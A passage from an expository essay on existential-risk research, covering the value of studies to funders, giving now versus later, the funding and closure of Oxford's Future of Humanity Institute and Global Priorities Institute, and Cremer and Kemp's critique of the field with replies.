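if the study were free. With only $90 million left to spend, it saves 29,700, which is 4,700 more than if it had bought bednets immediately. The study would be worth buying at any price below about $24 million.

A second study of the same kind is worth far less. If the first result was unfavourable, the second study is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would only raise the chance back to 20% and the foundation would still buy bednets. If the first result was favourable, a second study raises the expected number of lives by 5%, so the foundation should pay at most $4.3 million of its remaining $90 million for it. Since the study costs $10 million, the foundation should stop after one.

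Very large stakes can make a study less useful. Suppose the safety project would save 10 million lives if it worked. Even after an unfavourable result, its remaining 6% chance of working would be worth about 590,000 lives, so the foundation should fund the project whatever the study found. Someone who accepts the larger estimates of future lives therefore has little use for research into whether safety work does more good than bednets. They have more reason to pay for research that compares safety projects with one another, or that checks whether a project would increase the danger.

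### Spending now or later

A funder can also invest the money and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World* (2022), argues that donors who care equally about all generations should often do this with much of their money. Under Ramsey's formula, investments return δ + ηg a year, while the good an extra dollar does for a typical person falls by about ηg a year as people get richer. A donor with no pure time preference therefore gains about δ a year by waiting, because other people are impatient.

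On Nordhaus's figures, $1 invested now grows to about $131 in a century, but each dollar then does about 1/52 as much good as it does today, so waiting multiplies the good done by about 2.5. If there is a 1% chance each year that the fund fails, because a government seizes it, its managers change its purpose or civilisation ends, the multiple falls to about 0.9 and giving now does more good.

That calculation is about helping people as they grow richer. For existential risk, the main question is when money can reduce the danger most, since a fund that pays out in 2126 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2050. MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022) asks whether people today have an unusually large influence on the long-run future, and he doubts that they do. If 10^16 people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 10^-10,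 so we would need very strong evidence to conclude that we are among them. Knowledge also tends to improve. A donor in 1600 could hardly have known how to help the far future, and people in 2400 may think the same of donors now.

However, besides knowing that they are human, people alive today know that they live early, on a single planet, and soon after the invention of nuclear weapons. Each of these facts makes it more likely that they have great influence. Mogensen also disputes both arguments and replies that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous.

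A donor deciding when to spend only has to compare the present with the later dates at which they could still spend the money, and doesn't have to settle whether this is the most influential century in history. A donor who expects a short time of perils should spend most of the money soon. There is a reason to save if they expect a great danger in 200 years and better knowledge of how to prevent it.

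Early spending can also have growing effects by creating a field. The Future of Humanity Institute began with only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its administrator became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its AI governance team left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. This history supports having funded research around 2005, but it is weaker evidence for funding research now that the field is larger. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, both funds work now and invests money to give later. Its programme on catastrophic risks received $10.8 million in 2025, including contributions to a Patient Philanthropy Fund, and supported 15 grantees.

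### The institutions and their money

FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, about ten times what the Oxford Martin School, its first funder, had provided from 2006 to 2012 through an initial multi-year grant and its extensions.

The institute couldn't spend much of that grant. According to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had too little administrative capacity to hire people quickly, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. He reports that getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg admits that his account is not impartial. Daily Nous' *The End of the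 Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions, but it relies on his report and the institute's own statement. Whoever was at fault, more money would have funded very little research there after 2020, so extra funding for a small field doesn't always produce much more research.

A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, closed soon afterwards, at the end of July 2025. Founded in 2018, it worked on philosophy, economics and psychology. Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen, Tarsney, Thomas, Thorstad and Wilkinson all worked there, so it employed many of the philosophers on both sides of the argument about strong longtermism. It also depended on some of the same money. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling about £2.4 million, on top of earlier support.

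Much of the field's work is now about AI. The AI governance team became FHI's largest, and the Global Priorities Institute's final list of publications has separate sections on the risks from AI and on digital minds. Other groups still work on older dangers. Founders Pledge, for example, funds unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants to help people and farm animals at over $400 million. If the $1 billion includes all of these grants, roughly $600 million went to everything else, and only part of that went to catastrophic risk. Even so, Bostrom's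 description of the subject as almost unfunded is no longer accurate.

### A criticism from inside the field

The most detailed criticism of how researchers study existential risk is *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Cremer and Kemp, who were themselves researchers in the field, at FHI and the Cambridge centre. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to develop beyond their present biological form.

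Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. Yet these views shaped the field's central definition. Under Bostrom's classification, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this strange.

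Cremer and Kemp add that the researchers are unrepresentative. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors fund much of their research. In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp also argue that this approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

Researchers' values affect which remedies they consider. Ord thinks AI is the largest existential risk, but Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommends research on making it safe rather than a delay or halt to its development. They think the field too readily assumes that nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research.

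Cremer and Kemp also find a problem in Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. People can't tell whether they have protected that potential before they know what it includes. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone can agree to avoid extinction, but choices between freedom and security, or between faster and slower technical progress, can't wait for the reflection to finish.

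#### Vulnerability and combined crises

Cremer and Kemp object to the field's method, in which researchers list dangers, such as asteroids or engineered viruses, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are to a danger, and what harm their response to it might do. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could do enormous damage if it hit the infrastructure that world trade depends on. If governments held down temperatures by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war then stopped the spraying for years, the climate could warm very quickly.

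A list of individual risks can miss existential risks that come from a combination of events. Suppose a failed harvest and a collapse of world trade each have a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, and that humanity could survive either one but not both. Neither is an existential risk on its own. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a failed harvest raises the chance of a trade collapse to 50%, the chance of both is 5%.

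This is a good criticism of any study that treats dangers separately, and Alexandrie and Eden's work on population gives longtermists a further reason to care about disasters that don't kill everyone. But combining dangers means estimating how each affects the others, usually with even less data. Ord partly allows for such effects by counting some disasters as "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to separate risk factors neatly from direct causes.

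Cremer and Kemp also think that speculative dangers get too much attention because it is easier to tell a complete story about them. They write that a field looking for one hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Bostrom had worried about the opposite mistake, that researchers would prefer minor risks with plenty of data. Either mistake is possible, but the field's record gives some support to Cremer and Kemp. Beard and co-authors (2020) reviewed the field's methods and found that researchers still often rely on poorly made estimates when better methods exist.

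#### Harm from the research itself

Fear of extinction could help governments justify extreme powers. Cremer and Kemp point to the nuclear age, when the threat of sudden war led the United States to give one person authority to launch its nuclear weapons and to keep much more information secret. They are alarmed by Bostrom's 2019 paper on what would happen if a future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. The paper discusses making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could intervene in time.

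Bostrom can answer that he had already warned in 2013 that people might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and the loss of civil liberties, and that the result could be a net increase in existential risk. But a government that wanted the surveillance could ignore a warning in an academic paper.

#### The reforms and the replies

Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely disasters are separately from how bad they would be, and having researchers state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They want the field to borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning and to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. They would also put the field's policy proposals to citizens' assemblies, and then to a wider group of citizens for approval.

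There is little to say against the first of these reforms. Researchers can estimate the chance that a virus kills 90% of people without agreeing on population ethics. Estimates of probability are harder to separate from ethics for existential catastrophes other than extinction, since nobody can estimate the chance of a ruined future without a view of what would count as one.

More varied recruitment would probably help, but Cremer and Kemp expect a lot from it. They rely on research in which diverse groups solved problems better than groups of individually more accurate people. Diversity improves an average only if people make different mistakes. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were a million times lower in odds than in percentages. They shared this mistake, so asking more of them would not have removed it. Disagreement was also more common than their paper suggests.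 The Global Priorities Institute published both Greaves and MacAskill's case for the value of reducing existential risk and Thorstad's objections to it.

Future people can't attend a citizens' assembly, and the assembly would have to decide whether their absence matters. Bostrom thought it plausible that most people would support reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, even if only the living had a say. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that most people would support it but not make it the top priority.

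A citizens' assembly is also slow. In 2020 FHI researchers gave several governments forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic, which would have been useless if they had needed public approval first. The case for asking citizens first is far stronger for surveillance of whole populations, or for an attack on a country building a dangerous technology, because these would be much harder to undo than a bad forecast.
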